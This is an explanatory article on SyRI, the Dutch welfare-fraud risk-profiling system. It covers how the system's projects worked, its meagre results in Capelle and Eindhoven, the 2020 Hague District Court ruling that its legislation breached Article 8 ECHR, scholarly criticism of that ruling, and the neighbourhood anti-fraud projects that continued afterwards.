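# SyRI, the Dutch welfare fraud detection system, and the 2020 court ruling against it

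## What was SyRI, how did it work and what did it find?

The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) to link personal data from several public bodies and find people at raised risk of committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. The system had its own basis in law from 2014. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that this legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and the government could no longer use SyRI in that form. The judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), is probably the best public description of the system, because the State had to explain in court some of what it had never published.

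### Origins

The practice predated the law. In 2003 several Dutch agencies signed a cooperation agreement on "intervention teams" to tackle tax fraud, benefit fraud and illegal employment together. A National Intervention Teams Steering Group (LSI) oversaw the work. A ministry official chaired it, and the tax administration, the municipalities, the benefit agencies, the immigration service, the police and the public prosecutor had seats.

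In 2005, a project named Waterproof compared water companies' consumption figures with the water boards' household records to check the living situation of people on social assistance (the Dutch benefit of last resort) in 65 municipalities. Presumably, very low water use could suggest that a claimant did not live at their registered address, and high use that someone registered as living alone was living with others. The data protection authority criticised the linking. In response, the ministry's investigation service built a closed environment, the "black box", where it linked files and developed risk profiles for the regional teams. The black box ended in 2010, but the linking continued. According to The Hague District Court, the LSI oversaw 160 intervention projects between 2008 and 2014, and 22 of them used SyRI or a precursor. Of the 21 of these that had finished, 19 focused on particular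 neighbourhoods.

Some of the demand came from local government. At a hearing recorded by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a witness named Sabir recalled a letter in which municipalities asked for more scope to link files. They had many claimants to check and few staff to do it. The same was true of UWV, which runs employee insurance, and SVB, which pays state pensions and child benefit.

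The bill that followed was meant to give a legal basis to a method already in use, then called SARI, as noted by the Raad van State (2013), or Council of State, which advises the government on all its bills. The new act took effect on 1 January 2014, according to the Staatsblad (2013), the official bulletin of laws. It amended the SUWI Act, which governs how work and income agencies are organised. Section 64 of the SUWI Act lets public bodies pool data to combat fraud, and section 65 provides for SyRI. A decree, the Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014), set out the details. The new rules were tighter than the cooperation agreement, which had covered fraud "and related abuses". According to a government note to the Tweede Kamer, the bill no longer contained those words, so that SyRI could serve only purposes named in the act.

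In its advice on the draft decree, *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak* (Staatscourant, 2014), the Council of State criticised the list of data that SyRI could process. The list was supposed to set a limit, but in the Council's view it was so broad that it was hard to think of a personal detail it excluded, and it seemed designed to leave the authorities as much room as possible. The Council also warned that vaguely defined risk models could turn data linking into a "fishing expedition".

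The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, replied that the list matched the data that municipalities and benefit agencies could already obtain to check claims. Because projects would differ in theme, he did not want to rule anything out beforehand, and the participants would decide what they needed for each project. He gave way on details, such as limiting health insurance data to whether a person had insurance. He also changed "detention data" to "grounds for exclusion from benefits", arguing that the agencies only needed to know that someone was in prison and therefore not entitled to payments. He kept administrative fines on the list, against the Council's advice.

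### A project, step by step

A project began when a collaborative alliance, meaning two or more public bodies that had agreed to share data under section 64, sent a request to the minister. Municipalities, UWV, SVB, the tax administration, the immigration service and the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate could all take part. The request had to state the project's aim and duration, the data each participant would supply, and the indicators and risk model the alliance wanted to use. Each participant also had to show that its own data were necessary and that the harm to people's interests was not disproportionate. The LSI gave advice, the minister approved the project and set a start date, and a notice appeared in the Staatscourant, the government gazette.

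The decree defines a risk indicator as information that makes a particular circumstance plausible, such as undeclared cohabitation. It defines a risk model as a predetermined set of these indicators that shows whether there is a raised risk of fraud. The ministry planned models aimed at companies and at addresses, but by the time of the court case the Inspectorate had validated only one model, the "neighbourhood-oriented approach".

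The alliance could draw on 17 categories of data:

- work, trade, taxes, property, pensions and debts;
- benefits, allowances and subsidies, and grounds for exclusion from them;
- identity and housing;
- administrative sanctions, permits, and a person's record of compliance with the law;
- education funding, civic integration duties, duties to look for work or retrain, and health insurance status.

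The files went to the Benefits Intelligence Agency (Inlichtingenbureau), a foundation that normally handles data exchange for municipalities. It merged them and replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes, keeping the key in a separate file. Software then compared the coded records with the risk model. Any person, company or address the model flagged became a "potential hit". The agency used the key to decode the hits, sent those records to the Inspectorate, and had four weeks to destroy everything it still held.

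Human analysts at the Inspectorate then checked the decrypted records for an innocent explanation of the discrepancies. If they found none, the minister issued a risk report, a notice that a named person or company deserved investigation. The body that received the report had to investigate with its ordinary powers and could impose a sanction only on the basis of what it found, not on the report alone. The person concerned could then object and appeal.

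When the analysts cleared people, the ministry had to destroy their data within four weeks of the end of the analysis. Risk reports stayed in a register for two years, and the police and the public prosecutor, who could not join an alliance, could ask to receive them. The participants had to tell the ministry what had come of the reports within 20 months of the start of the project, so that it could improve the model. In a letter to parliament, *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2014), Asscher conceded that the law set no limit on how long agencies could keep the risk reports they received. The agencies kept their own files under their own rules, and might need the reports later in an appeal.

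### Points and a cut-off

Ministers described the matching as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and looked for discrepancies. In court, the State gave slightly more detail, explaining that the risk model consisted of risk indicators, links and a cut-off point. Each indicator carried points based on the purpose of the investigation and how likely the indicator was to occur, with less likely indicators carrying more points. A case that scored below the cut-off did not become a potential hit. It is not obvious how this scoring fits with a decision tree, which normally applies a series of tests instead of adding up points, and the State kept the actual model secret.

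The table shows how such a score might work. The people, the points and the cut-off of 8 are invented. The indicators resemble examples from the State or the legislative history.

| Indicator | Points | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance as a single person, but healthcare allowance as a married couple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings account known to the tax administration but not to the municipal welfare office | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
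| Several vehicles registered in a short time | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **5** | **8** |

A and C become potential hits and B does not. A may be cheating, or may have separated last month and one agency has not yet updated its records. C meets the cut-off exactly, and would not have become a potential hit with one car fewer.

Weighting by improbability is unreliable on its own because rarity is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose A is in a hypothetical district of 10,000 households, 100 of which commit fraud, and A's combination of facts occurs in 40 of those 100 and in 1 percent of the 9,900 honest households. The combination is rare, but 99 of the 139 households the model flags have done nothing wrong. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the combination occurs among fraudsters than among everybody else. The State maintained that the Inspectorate had validated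 the model and that the indicators had proved effective in practice, but it did not show how.

The human check was meant to catch such errors, or at least the obvious ones. In *High-Risk Citizens*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Braun reports another fictitious example, this one from a ministry spokesman. A model that doesn't account for retirement homes finds dozens of state pensioners at one address and flags them all for living together without reporting it. An analyst would see the mistake at once, discard the hits and have the model adjusted. The analyst would find it harder to spot a wrongly recorded separation from the records alone.

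### What residents knew

Nobody received a personal notice that SyRI had processed their data or that there was a risk report about them. People could ask whether they were in the register, but only if they knew about it. Asscher wrote in his letter that notifying everyone would take disproportionate effort and would reveal the method to "calculating citizens", who could adapt their behaviour.

Residents did get general announcements. The ministry had a model letter that municipalities could send to residents, though no law required it, and notices appeared in free local papers. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018), for example, announced that from 25 June 2018 the city and other agencies would combine the data of all households in two districts and part of a third postcode area to combat fraud with benefits and income-dependent schemes. It said the data would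 be deleted within four weeks unless an "unexpected combination" emerged, in which case a team would look into the household. The notice described the linking as anonymous, but this was true only of the first phase, because the names of households with a hit were then restored.

The notice left out what would count as unexpected. The indicators, the model, the method of analysis and the exact data used in each project all stayed secret, and this secrecy was later a major factor in the court's ruling.

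### The five projects

Five SyRI projects started under the new legislation:

- G.A.L.O.P. II in Eindhoven, which covered a residential district and an industrial area where the applicants complained of neglect and intimidation;
- an address-fraud project in the Afrikaander neighbourhood of Rotterdam;
- "Vulnerable neighbourhoods" in Capelle aan den IJssel, a town next to Rotterdam;
- Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam;
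- Schalkwijk in Haarlem.

The State confirmed at the hearing that all five were in so-called problem districts, a choice that fed the argument over discrimination. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that the authorities carried out two of the five and cancelled the rest. The two must be Eindhoven and Capelle, because the ministry published final reports only for those. According to DutchNews.nl (2019), Rotterdam's mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, stopped a SyRI experiment in one neighbourhood in the summer of 2019 because "it went too far". This was presumably Bloemhof and Hillesluis, where checks were due to run until that October.

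### Capelle aan den IJssel

Capelle is the best-documented project and the one people have most often got wrong. Its final report, *Wijkgerichte Aanpak Kwetsbare buurten in Capelle aan den IJssel* (2018), comes from VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, which helped run the project. The town of about 66,000 people chose five neighbourhoods with a lot of debt, subletting and poverty. The project's target groups included single-parent families and migrant workers.

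The team began its operations on 1 April 2016, before the minister had approved the use of SyRI. There was a further delay because the Benefits Intelligence Agency lacked the capacity to process Capelle and Eindhoven at the same time. In the meantime, the team worked with addresses that the participating agencies contributed from their own records and from what the report calls "professional intuition". It discussed 113 such addresses at 15 meetings and paid visits where it saw reason to. SyRI later delivered its own list of 41 addresses.

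The project as a whole produced about €498,000 in reported gains. The municipality ended 15 benefits and counted €317,225 in savings, repayments and fines. The tax administration corrected €120,000 in allowances, SVB reported €47,000 and UWV €13,938. Nearly half of the total, €240,000, was an estimate of future payments avoided, not money recovered. The report does not attribute any specific amount to SyRI.

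But when AlgorithmWatch asked for results, according to Braun, the ministry replied that Capelle had yielded 113 risk reports and €496,000, and that 62 of the 113 cases involved no violation. Readers naturally took these figures as SyRI's record, which gave the impression that more than half of its suspects were innocent.

Buitenweg, a member of parliament for the green-left party GroenLinks, asked the government whether the figure was right. In the written exchange, Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Ministers van Sociale Zaken* (2018), State Secretary Van Ark answered in December 2018 that the 113 files, including the 62 without a violation, came from the agencies' cooperation under section 64 and that SyRI had not selected them. Separately, SyRI had generated 137 risk reports on individuals, which led to 41 addresses. The 62 out of 113 therefore describes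 the results of officials' own leads, not SyRI's error rate. Ten months later, PONT Data&Privacy's *SyRI* (2019), an article on a Dutch privacy site, still presented the 62 as SyRI's false positives, adding only that Van Ark denied it.

Asked what had happened at the 41 addresses, Van Ark replied that the ministry had destroyed the project's data, as the decree required, and could no longer reconstruct the whole procedure. In the same answer, she admitted that the Benefits Intelligence Agency should have deleted the source data and coded data for Eindhoven and Capelle within four weeks, but had done so almost a year and a half late. She added that only authorised staff could access the data in the meantime.

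Buitenweg asked about the project again a year later, after the ministry had published a report on it. In that second exchange, Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken* (2019), Van Ark acknowledged that SyRI's reports had played no role in the Capelle investigations because some data fields were wrong and the links did not work properly. The ministry had received the project report by March 2018, nine months before the first answer.

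But the published report gave a different reason, which Buitenweg quoted in a third round of questions, Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken* (2020). According to the report, the signals from SyRI had led to no further investigation because they mostly contained information that was already known or out of date, or had an ordinary explanation, such as a bank account managed by an administrator on the person's behalf. Van Ark replied in February 2020 that the ministry had published a draft by mistake. Rijksoverheid's *Brief bij antwoorden op Kamervragen over het gebruik van SyRI* shows that the final version went to parliament with that reply. It no longer contained the finding that SyRI had led to no investigations. Van Ark could not establish why the finding had been removed, but confirmed that, as far as could be traced,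 nobody in Capelle had come under investigation because of a SyRI report.

According to the final report, six files went to the municipality and six to a social outreach team, but it is unclear from the wording whether these files concerned the 41 SyRI addresses or the 113 others. Even if they concerned the SyRI addresses, their transfer does not show that they were investigated.

The best-known verdict on SyRI's results came from the newspaper de Volkskrant in June 2019. According to AlgorithmWatch, the newspaper found that none of the projects had detected new cases of fraud. DutchNews.nl more cautiously reported that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any. The stronger version is true of Capelle, where SyRI caught nobody because nobody followed up its reports, so its accuracy there remains untested. Van Ark's three answers don't give the number of risk reports or the outcome for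 Eindhoven, the other completed project.

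## Who took the State to court, and why did the judges rule against it?

Parliament passed the SyRI legislation in 2013 without a debate. Çapkurt and Schuurmans (2021), in *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter*, write that members mostly wanted to know whether the fines would cover the costs. The data protection authority had more serious doubts and advised the minister not to go ahead. Years later, civil rights organisations filed a freedom of information request for the risk models, and members of parliament asked for them too. The minister refused both requests, again on the grounds that fraudsters could adapt.

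### The parties

On 27 March 2018 a coalition of seven claimants summoned the State before the District Court of The Hague:

- NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists;
- Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, a network for the protection of civil rights;
- Privacy First, a privacy foundation;
- Koepel van DBC-Vrije Praktijken, an umbrella body for psychotherapists and psychiatrists that defends their patients' privacy;
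- the National Client Council (Landelijke Cliëntenraad), in which benefit claimants' representatives consult with the ministry and the agencies;
- two authors, one of them the columnist Maxim Februari, who joined, according to The Correspondent, to express a single wish: "Let me out."

The trade union federation FNV joined the claimants' side in September 2018 but brought no claims of its own. The UN rapporteur Philip Alston supported them with an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. The hearing took place on 29 October 2019.

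The judges ruled the claims of three of the seven claimants inadmissible before considering the merits. The National Client Council could not sue because it has no legal personality, a point the judges raised themselves, as the State had not objected. The two authors had given no facts suggesting that SyRI had processed their data, and the possibility that it might do so one day was not enough. Such facts are hard to provide when a system notifies nobody, though a resident of Bloemhof could probably have done so because of Rotterdam's public notice. The State also tried to exclude the psychotherapists' body, arguing that SyRI used no medical data, but the judges replied that other data, such as data on duties to return to work, could concern patients.

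In a case note for a Dutch law journal, Dommering (2020) found it peculiar that a case about individual privacy no longer included any individuals. Nobody SyRI had flagged took part.

### The test, and how the GDPR got into it

Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the constitution, but they can set it aside if it conflicts with a treaty provision that binds everyone. The court therefore decided the SyRI case under the European Convention on Human Rights.

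Article 8 of the Convention allows a government to interfere with private life on three conditions. The interference must have a clear enough basis in law. It must serve one of the aims listed in the article, in this case the economic wellbeing of the country. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it meets a pressing social need, is proportionate to its aim, and is the least intrusive way to achieve it. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so they argued only about whether the State could justify it.

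The coalition had also invoked the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and several articles of the GDPR. The judges did not rule on those articles separately, but they used general principles from the GDPR to interpret the word "necessary": transparency, purpose limitation (authorities may use data only for specified purposes) and data minimisation (they may use no more data than the purpose requires).

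The judges reasoned that the Convention sets a minimum level of protection. Where the EU Charter contains corresponding rights, it must offer at least as much protection and may offer more. The GDPR sets out the Charter's right to data protection in detail. From this, and from the way both parties had argued, the judges concluded that the minimum under Article 8 of the Convention includes the GDPR's principles.

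The conclusion doesn't follow, because if EU law must match the Convention and may exceed it, the Convention does not have to rise whenever EU law does. Dommering calls the reasoning circular and rejects the idea of a "ricochet" between two separate legal orders. On this view, the judges should have declared a conflict with the Charter and the GDPR as well. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, also find the link poorly supported, and suggest that it spared the court a more technical analysis and possible questions to the EU Court of Justice. Çapkurt and Schuurmans view the step more favourably because it strengthens people's protection. They add that the European Court of Human Rights already borrows data protection principles, although from a 1981 Council of Europe convention that does not include transparency as a principle.

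This weakness in the court's reasoning probably didn't change the result. The State had not disputed that the principles applied, and judges who applied the GDPR directly would have had to assess the same secret model.

### A dragnet or a simple decision tree?

The coalition called SyRI a dragnet that linked the files of large groups of people without a specific target. It said the system used data mining and deep learning, a technique in which software finds its own patterns in data. The coalition could cite an opinion on digitalisation in which the Council of State had used SyRI as an example and described it as in line with self-learning systems. The State answered that the Council was mistaken, and that SyRI was only the simple decision tree ministers had described and did not predict whether anyone would commit an offence.

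The Hague District Court could not tell which side was right, because the State had not disclosed the model, the indicators or anything else that would allow a check. It found that data could not be collected at random, since the decree listed the permitted data exhaustively. It also accepted, based on what ministers had told parliament, that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining at the time. But the legal definition of a risk model was wide enough to allow both, and the ministry could change the model after each project.

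The judges assessed what the legislation permitted, so the State's assurances about its current software did little to help its case. They made no finding that SyRI was a self-learning system.

### Was a risk report an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The coalition and FNV argued that a risk report was such a decision. They said the Inspectorate's analysts only removed false positives, which was not meaningful human involvement. The State denied that SyRI made automated decisions and argued that, if it did, the exceptions in the GDPR would cover them.

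The judges agreed with the coalition that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though it had no legal consequences in itself. They noted that the report stayed in the register for two years without the person's knowledge, and that police and prosecutors could use it. They counted this effect against the State under Article 8 but did not decide the question about Article 22.

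The EU Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 nearly four years later, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA did not grant or refuse loans, and a bank employee made the final decision. The Court still held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its score to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to Boardman and Lölfing's summary in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*.

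This helps the coalition's argument, because the presence of a human at the end of the chain is no longer decisive. According to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, a Dutch law article on the judgment's consequences, the deciding factor is how the score affects the behaviour of whoever receives it. In SyRI's case, analysts received the software's hits. If they discarded little beyond obvious errors, the software in effect chose who entered the register, but not if they examined each case seriously. It is unclear how many hits they discarded, though The Correspondent reports that the system picked out 1,263 addresses in Rotterdam, which gives an idea of the workload. The agencies that received the final reports could also ignore them, as happened in Capelle.

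Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions if national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a possible purpose. But the judges found SyRI's safeguards too weak for Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so they would have been unlikely to find them suitable under Article 22.

SCHUFA caused some alarm in the Dutch government, which received conflicting advice from the State's lawyers and the data protection authority. The authority's advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), covered tools that select tax returns and benefit applications for checks. According to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, an official study of such tools, the authority concluded that selecting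 someone this way is not automatically an automated decision. It set five conditions under which Article 22 does not apply and stressed that human involvement has to be meaningful. On that reading, too, whether Article 22 applied to SyRI would depend on what the analysts actually did.

### A precedent about DNA

The coalition relied mainly on European judgments about the interception of communications. The judges found these of limited use because they concerned criminal investigations and national security. The judges preferred *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights had ruled on the British police's storage of fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles. The facts of that case were hardly closer to SyRI, but the judgment contained general standards for data protection. Under these standards, the law has to set clear and detailed rules on matters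 such as storage, access by third parties and destruction, so that people have guarantees against abuse and arbitrariness.

The European Court had also remarked that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance. The Dutch judges acknowledged that the Netherlands had made no such claim about SyRI, but they held it to the same responsibility because the technology was developing fast and people could hardly judge how such a system affected their private lives.

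In *S. and Marper*, the European Court did not decide whether the legal basis was clear enough, because that question overlapped with whether the interference was necessary. The Hague judges followed this approach. They left open whether the SyRI legislation was sufficiently accessible and foreseeable, and went on to consider necessity.

Appelman and colleagues doubt that this was justified. They think it gives secrecy some legitimacy by treating it as a defect that enough safeguards can repair. Rachovitsa and Johann, in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, consider digital welfare systems likely to fail the legality requirement itself. Their view has some merit, because the law has to be foreseeable so that people can adjust their conduct to it, and the State kept the model secret so that they could not adjust theirs. But claimants could know the rules on benefits without knowing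 how the authorities chose whom to check. It is not obvious that the foreseeability requirement covers that choice, and the judges did not have to decide whether it does.

### Was there a pressing social need?

The State won on this point. It cited €153 million in social security fraud, between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and €135 million in damage to society. The coalition did not contest these sums, but argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing and that the real problem lay "at the gate". It said agencies would have less need to investigate people afterwards if they demanded better proof when people applied.

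The coalition did not persuade the judges that stricter checks on applications would make SyRI unnecessary. The judges reasoned that fraud undermines support for a system that taxpayers fund, and that the government should use new technology to fight it. They also found that the Convention did not require the State to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

This standard is easy to meet, because the sums measure the fraud problem as a whole, not how much of it SyRI could have found. A comment on OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website, called the judges' acceptance somewhat disappointing but consistent with the leeway that the Convention gives national authorities. SyRI's poor results therefore played almost no part in its defeat.

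### Why the safeguards fell short

The State could point to several safeguards, including a closed list of data, coded records and deadlines for deletion. It also cited rulings in which the highest court for social security cases had accepted linking files to select people for checks. The judges agreed that risk profiling was not unlawful in itself. But the earlier cases involved limited data and profiles that objective criteria could justify. SyRI involved far more data, and nobody outside the government could see its criteria.

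The secrecy meant that people did not know what had caused a risk report, so they could hardly defend themselves against it. People who were never flagged could not check whether the authorities had been right to process their data. The judges held that they too had an interest in knowing this, even if the ministry deleted the data within weeks.

Secrecy also prevented the judges from assessing the risk of discrimination. The coalition argued that SyRI was self-confirming because when the authorities search a poor neighbourhood, they find more irregularities there than in places they don't search, which strengthens its reputation as a problem area. The judges did not think that using SyRI only in such districts was necessarily disproportionate, but they saw a risk that it would make connections based on bias, for example about low socio-economic status or a migration background. Without seeing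 the model, they could not tell whether the State had dealt with that risk. The human check did not reassure them, because the way analysts made the final selection was also secret.

An indicator can be discriminatory without mentioning origin. Çapkurt and Schuurmans give the example of a model that treats owning a pet as a sign that someone is caring and therefore less likely to commit fraud. If people with a migration background keep pets less often, fewer of them benefit. Someone would have to see the indicator and test its effects to notice this. The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

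The other main failing was that nobody independently reviewed the combined data before a project began. Each agency had to show only that its own data were necessary. A municipality might justify supplying its housing records, the tax administration its data on assets, and UWV its employment data, without anyone asking whether it was proportionate to combine all three for every household in a district. The State argued that the separate reviews added up to a complete one, but the judges disagreed.

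The LSI, the steering group that advised on projects, could not fill the gap because its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The Inspectorate had a seat on the LSI, could take part in a project, and also analysed the results. The judges could not establish whether the Inspectorate's departments were sufficiently separate.

Finally, the State had carried out one data protection impact assessment for the legislation and none for the individual projects. The GDPR allows this in some circumstances, but the assessment dated from before the GDPR applied. The State also did not explain why it could not have assessed each project, when there were only five. Human Rights Watch (2020) welcomed this part of the ruling as support for assessing each local use of such a system. But Appelman and colleagues point out that the judges did not treat the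 missing assessments as a violation in themselves.

### What the court ordered

The court ruled that section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree breach Article 8 and so have no binding effect for the four remaining organisations and those whose interests they represent. Limiting the ruling to these parties probably makes little practical difference, because Privacy First represents all citizens of the Netherlands under its articles of association. Section 64, which lets agencies share data in an alliance without SyRI, remained in force.

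The coalition lost most of its other claims:

| What the coalition asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A declaration that sections 64 and 65 and Chapter 5a have no binding effect | Succeeded for section 65 and Chapter 5a, failed for section 64 |
| Separate rulings that the legislation and the data processing broke higher law | Failed, because the declaration left no independent interest in them |
| A ruling that the tax administration had breached its duty of confidentiality | Failed, partly for lack of substantiation |
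| Disclosure of the models and indicators used in Eindhoven and Capelle | Failed, because a route through the administrative courts was available and the ruling created no duty to disclose |
| A ruling that the Benefits Intelligence Agency lacked a required data processing agreement | Failed for lack of an independent interest and sufficient explanation |
| A ban on processing personal data in SyRI | Not assessed, because the judges read it as concerning only the two authors |
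| Destruction of all data collected for SyRI | Failed as too general and too dependent on individual circumstances |

The ruling ended the use of SyRI in practice, since the minister had lost the legal basis for it. The order itself contains no ban, although a note by the American Society of International Law describes the court as having ordered one. The judges did not decide whether the legislation breached specific articles of the GDPR or the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

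### Did the judges put too much weight on transparency?

Appelman and colleagues think the case focused too much on how the technology worked and what to call it. They agree that judges need to see the indicators and the model, but only as a precondition for the more important question of whether treating people this way is justified at all, since even a fully public SyRI could be unacceptable. Çapkurt and Schuurmans in effect reply that the judges could not have gone further because, without the model, they could not measure the intrusion or weigh it against the benefits. This seems right on the evidence before the court. The State lost because it had made it impossible for the judges to decide whether the system was justified.

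The complaint about discrimination is harder to dismiss. Appelman and colleagues argue that the judges made a political and social problem look technical by treating it as something that transparency and safeguards could fix. Leijten, in *The Dutch SyRI Case*, adds that the focus on privacy obscured the right to social security, which also requires transparency and equal treatment. But Leijten also explains that the case took this form because claimants generally cannot rely directly on international social rights in a Dutch court, and the Convention protects social security only in part. The coalition had not based any claim on Article 14 of the Convention, which prohibits discrimination, and the judges had not seen the model, so it would have been difficult for them to find a breach of that article.

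The narrow reasoning also left the legislature considerable room. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, consider the ruling an important reminder of data protection principles, but think its immediate effect is limited because the judges tied it to the circumstances of the case. Dommering similarly concludes that politicians can still set the direction if they respect privacy more carefully. The judges objected to keeping the model secret "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", but did not insist that it be published. This suggests that a new law could keep the indicators from the public if, for instance, an independent body examined them and approved each combination of data in advance.

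## Did the ruling end this kind of profiling in the Netherlands?

The ruling ended SyRI, but not the neighbourhood projects that SyRI was meant to support. The government gave up the software fairly easily because hardly anyone was using it. The agencies continued to choose districts and check residents together into the 2020s. They stopped because of a policy decision, not a court order.

### No appeal and no successor

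State Secretary Van Ark told parliament in a letter on 23 April 2020 that the State would not appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved effective, efficient or useful to the agencies. She said that no SyRI projects were running, that no new applications had come in for some time, and that the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment would refuse any that did. But she also wrote that it was not yet settled in every respect what the right to privacy means for new technologies, and that she wanted to develop a new instrument with better safeguards. Without an appeal, no higher court examined the disputed reasoning about the GDPR and Article 8.

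The government never introduced the new instrument. In April 2022, two ministers reported that SyRI's former users saw no need for another risk model and that nobody had shown convincingly what one would add. Their letter, *Structuur van de uitvoering werk en inkomen* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2022), adds "for completeness" that SyRI's data processing had led to no further investigation or enforcement by the participants. If the ministers were right, SyRI caught nobody in Eindhoven either, which Van Ark's earlier answers had left unclear.

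They also wrote that all SyRI data had been destroyed within the statutory retention periods. This seems to conflict with Van Ark's earlier admission that the Benefits Intelligence Agency had missed the deadline for Eindhoven and Capelle.

Section 65 of the SUWI Act, SyRI's legal basis, stayed in the Act for years after the system ended, because the judges could declare it non-binding but only the legislature could remove it. A bill mainly about proactive services by benefit agencies would remove it retroactively to 5 February 2020. In May 2026 the responsible minister had to correct the bill because its commencement clause referred to the wrong provisions (Aartsen, *Wijziging van de Wet structuur uitvoeringsorganisatie werk en inkomen*, 2026). A parliamentary committee was still debating the bill on 7 September 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg*, 2026). A draft decree,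 the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Besluit proactieve dienstverlening SZW*, would also remove SyRI's basis from the SUWI Decree.

### How the neighbourhood projects continued

Van Ark's letter of April 2020 also said that cooperation within the LSI, the steering group for joint anti-fraud projects, had to continue. It could, because it rested on section 64, which the court had left in force. By January 2023 about 170 municipalities took part. In a letter that month, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid described how a neighbourhood project worked:

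1. VNG analysed districts using public statistics and asked the other partners whether they had an interest in one of them. The municipality then proposed a project, and a regional anti-fraud platform approved the plan.
2. Each agency searched its own records, by its own criteria, for "signals". A signal was normally an address with a suspected breach of the rules attached to it.
3. The agencies uploaded their signals to separate folders in a secure system run by the Labour Inspectorate. They could not open each other's folders.
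4. The municipal project leader listed the addresses in which at least two agencies had an interest, and representatives discussed them at a "case table". They checked whether the suspicion was still current and agreed who would investigate.

If a municipality notices unusual water use at an address and SVB suspects that a pensioner there has an undeclared partner, the address goes to the case table. If only SVB suspects something, it can still investigate, but outside the project. SyRI would have taken data on every household in the district and looked for the discrepancy itself. The ministry relied on this difference when it called the newer method human work and not an automated process.

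The method wasn't really new. It closely resembles what officials did in Capelle while they waited for SyRI.

Software also helped to decide which addresses officials discussed at the case table. According to the same letter, the benefits office (Dienst Toeslagen, which pays income-dependent allowances) selected addresses partly by using a risk score from its own classification model until mid-July 2020.

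### Overvecht and the charge of a second SyRI

Much of this became public through journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation with the Dutch radio programme Argos, began with a freedom of information request to Utrecht about algorithms that predict welfare fraud. The city replied that it had no city-wide system but was taking part in a project in Overvecht, a low-income district. According to Gemeente Utrecht's *Verdiepend onderzoek naar LSI-Overvecht* (2022), the project ran from December 2019 to March 2022, so it continued for two years after the ruling.

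The journalists found that the LSI partners had profiled dozens of low-income neighbourhoods in the same way. The documents listed risk indicators that allowed officials to flag a single mother because she had given birth while receiving benefits, or a resident because their partner lived abroad. Other data included age, gender, water and electricity use, vehicles, bank accounts and debts.

The ministry maintained that the agencies' signals were directly linked to the conditions for receiving a benefit. This is true of having too much money in the bank, but much less true of having a baby, which breaks no rule and matters only if an official infers from it that the recipient has an undeclared partner.

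After the ruling, SyRI's own model was out of use, and the agencies no longer sent complete files to a central body for matching. The SyRI coalition therefore overstated the technical continuity when it concluded that the government had quietly continued with a slightly adapted SyRI. Tijmen Wisman, chair of Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, likewise said that after the ruling "these practices simply continued". *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt* (Omtzigt and Van Gennip, 2023) records the minister's account that SyRI was only one means of selecting risks and that the LSI was the alliance that had used it.

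The coalition's case is stronger on the legal principles. *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM* (Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak, 2020) names transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation as the principles the SyRI legislation failed to meet. The section 64 projects did better on data minimisation, because each agency shared only the addresses it had selected. They did little better on transparency, since the indicators came out only through information requests.

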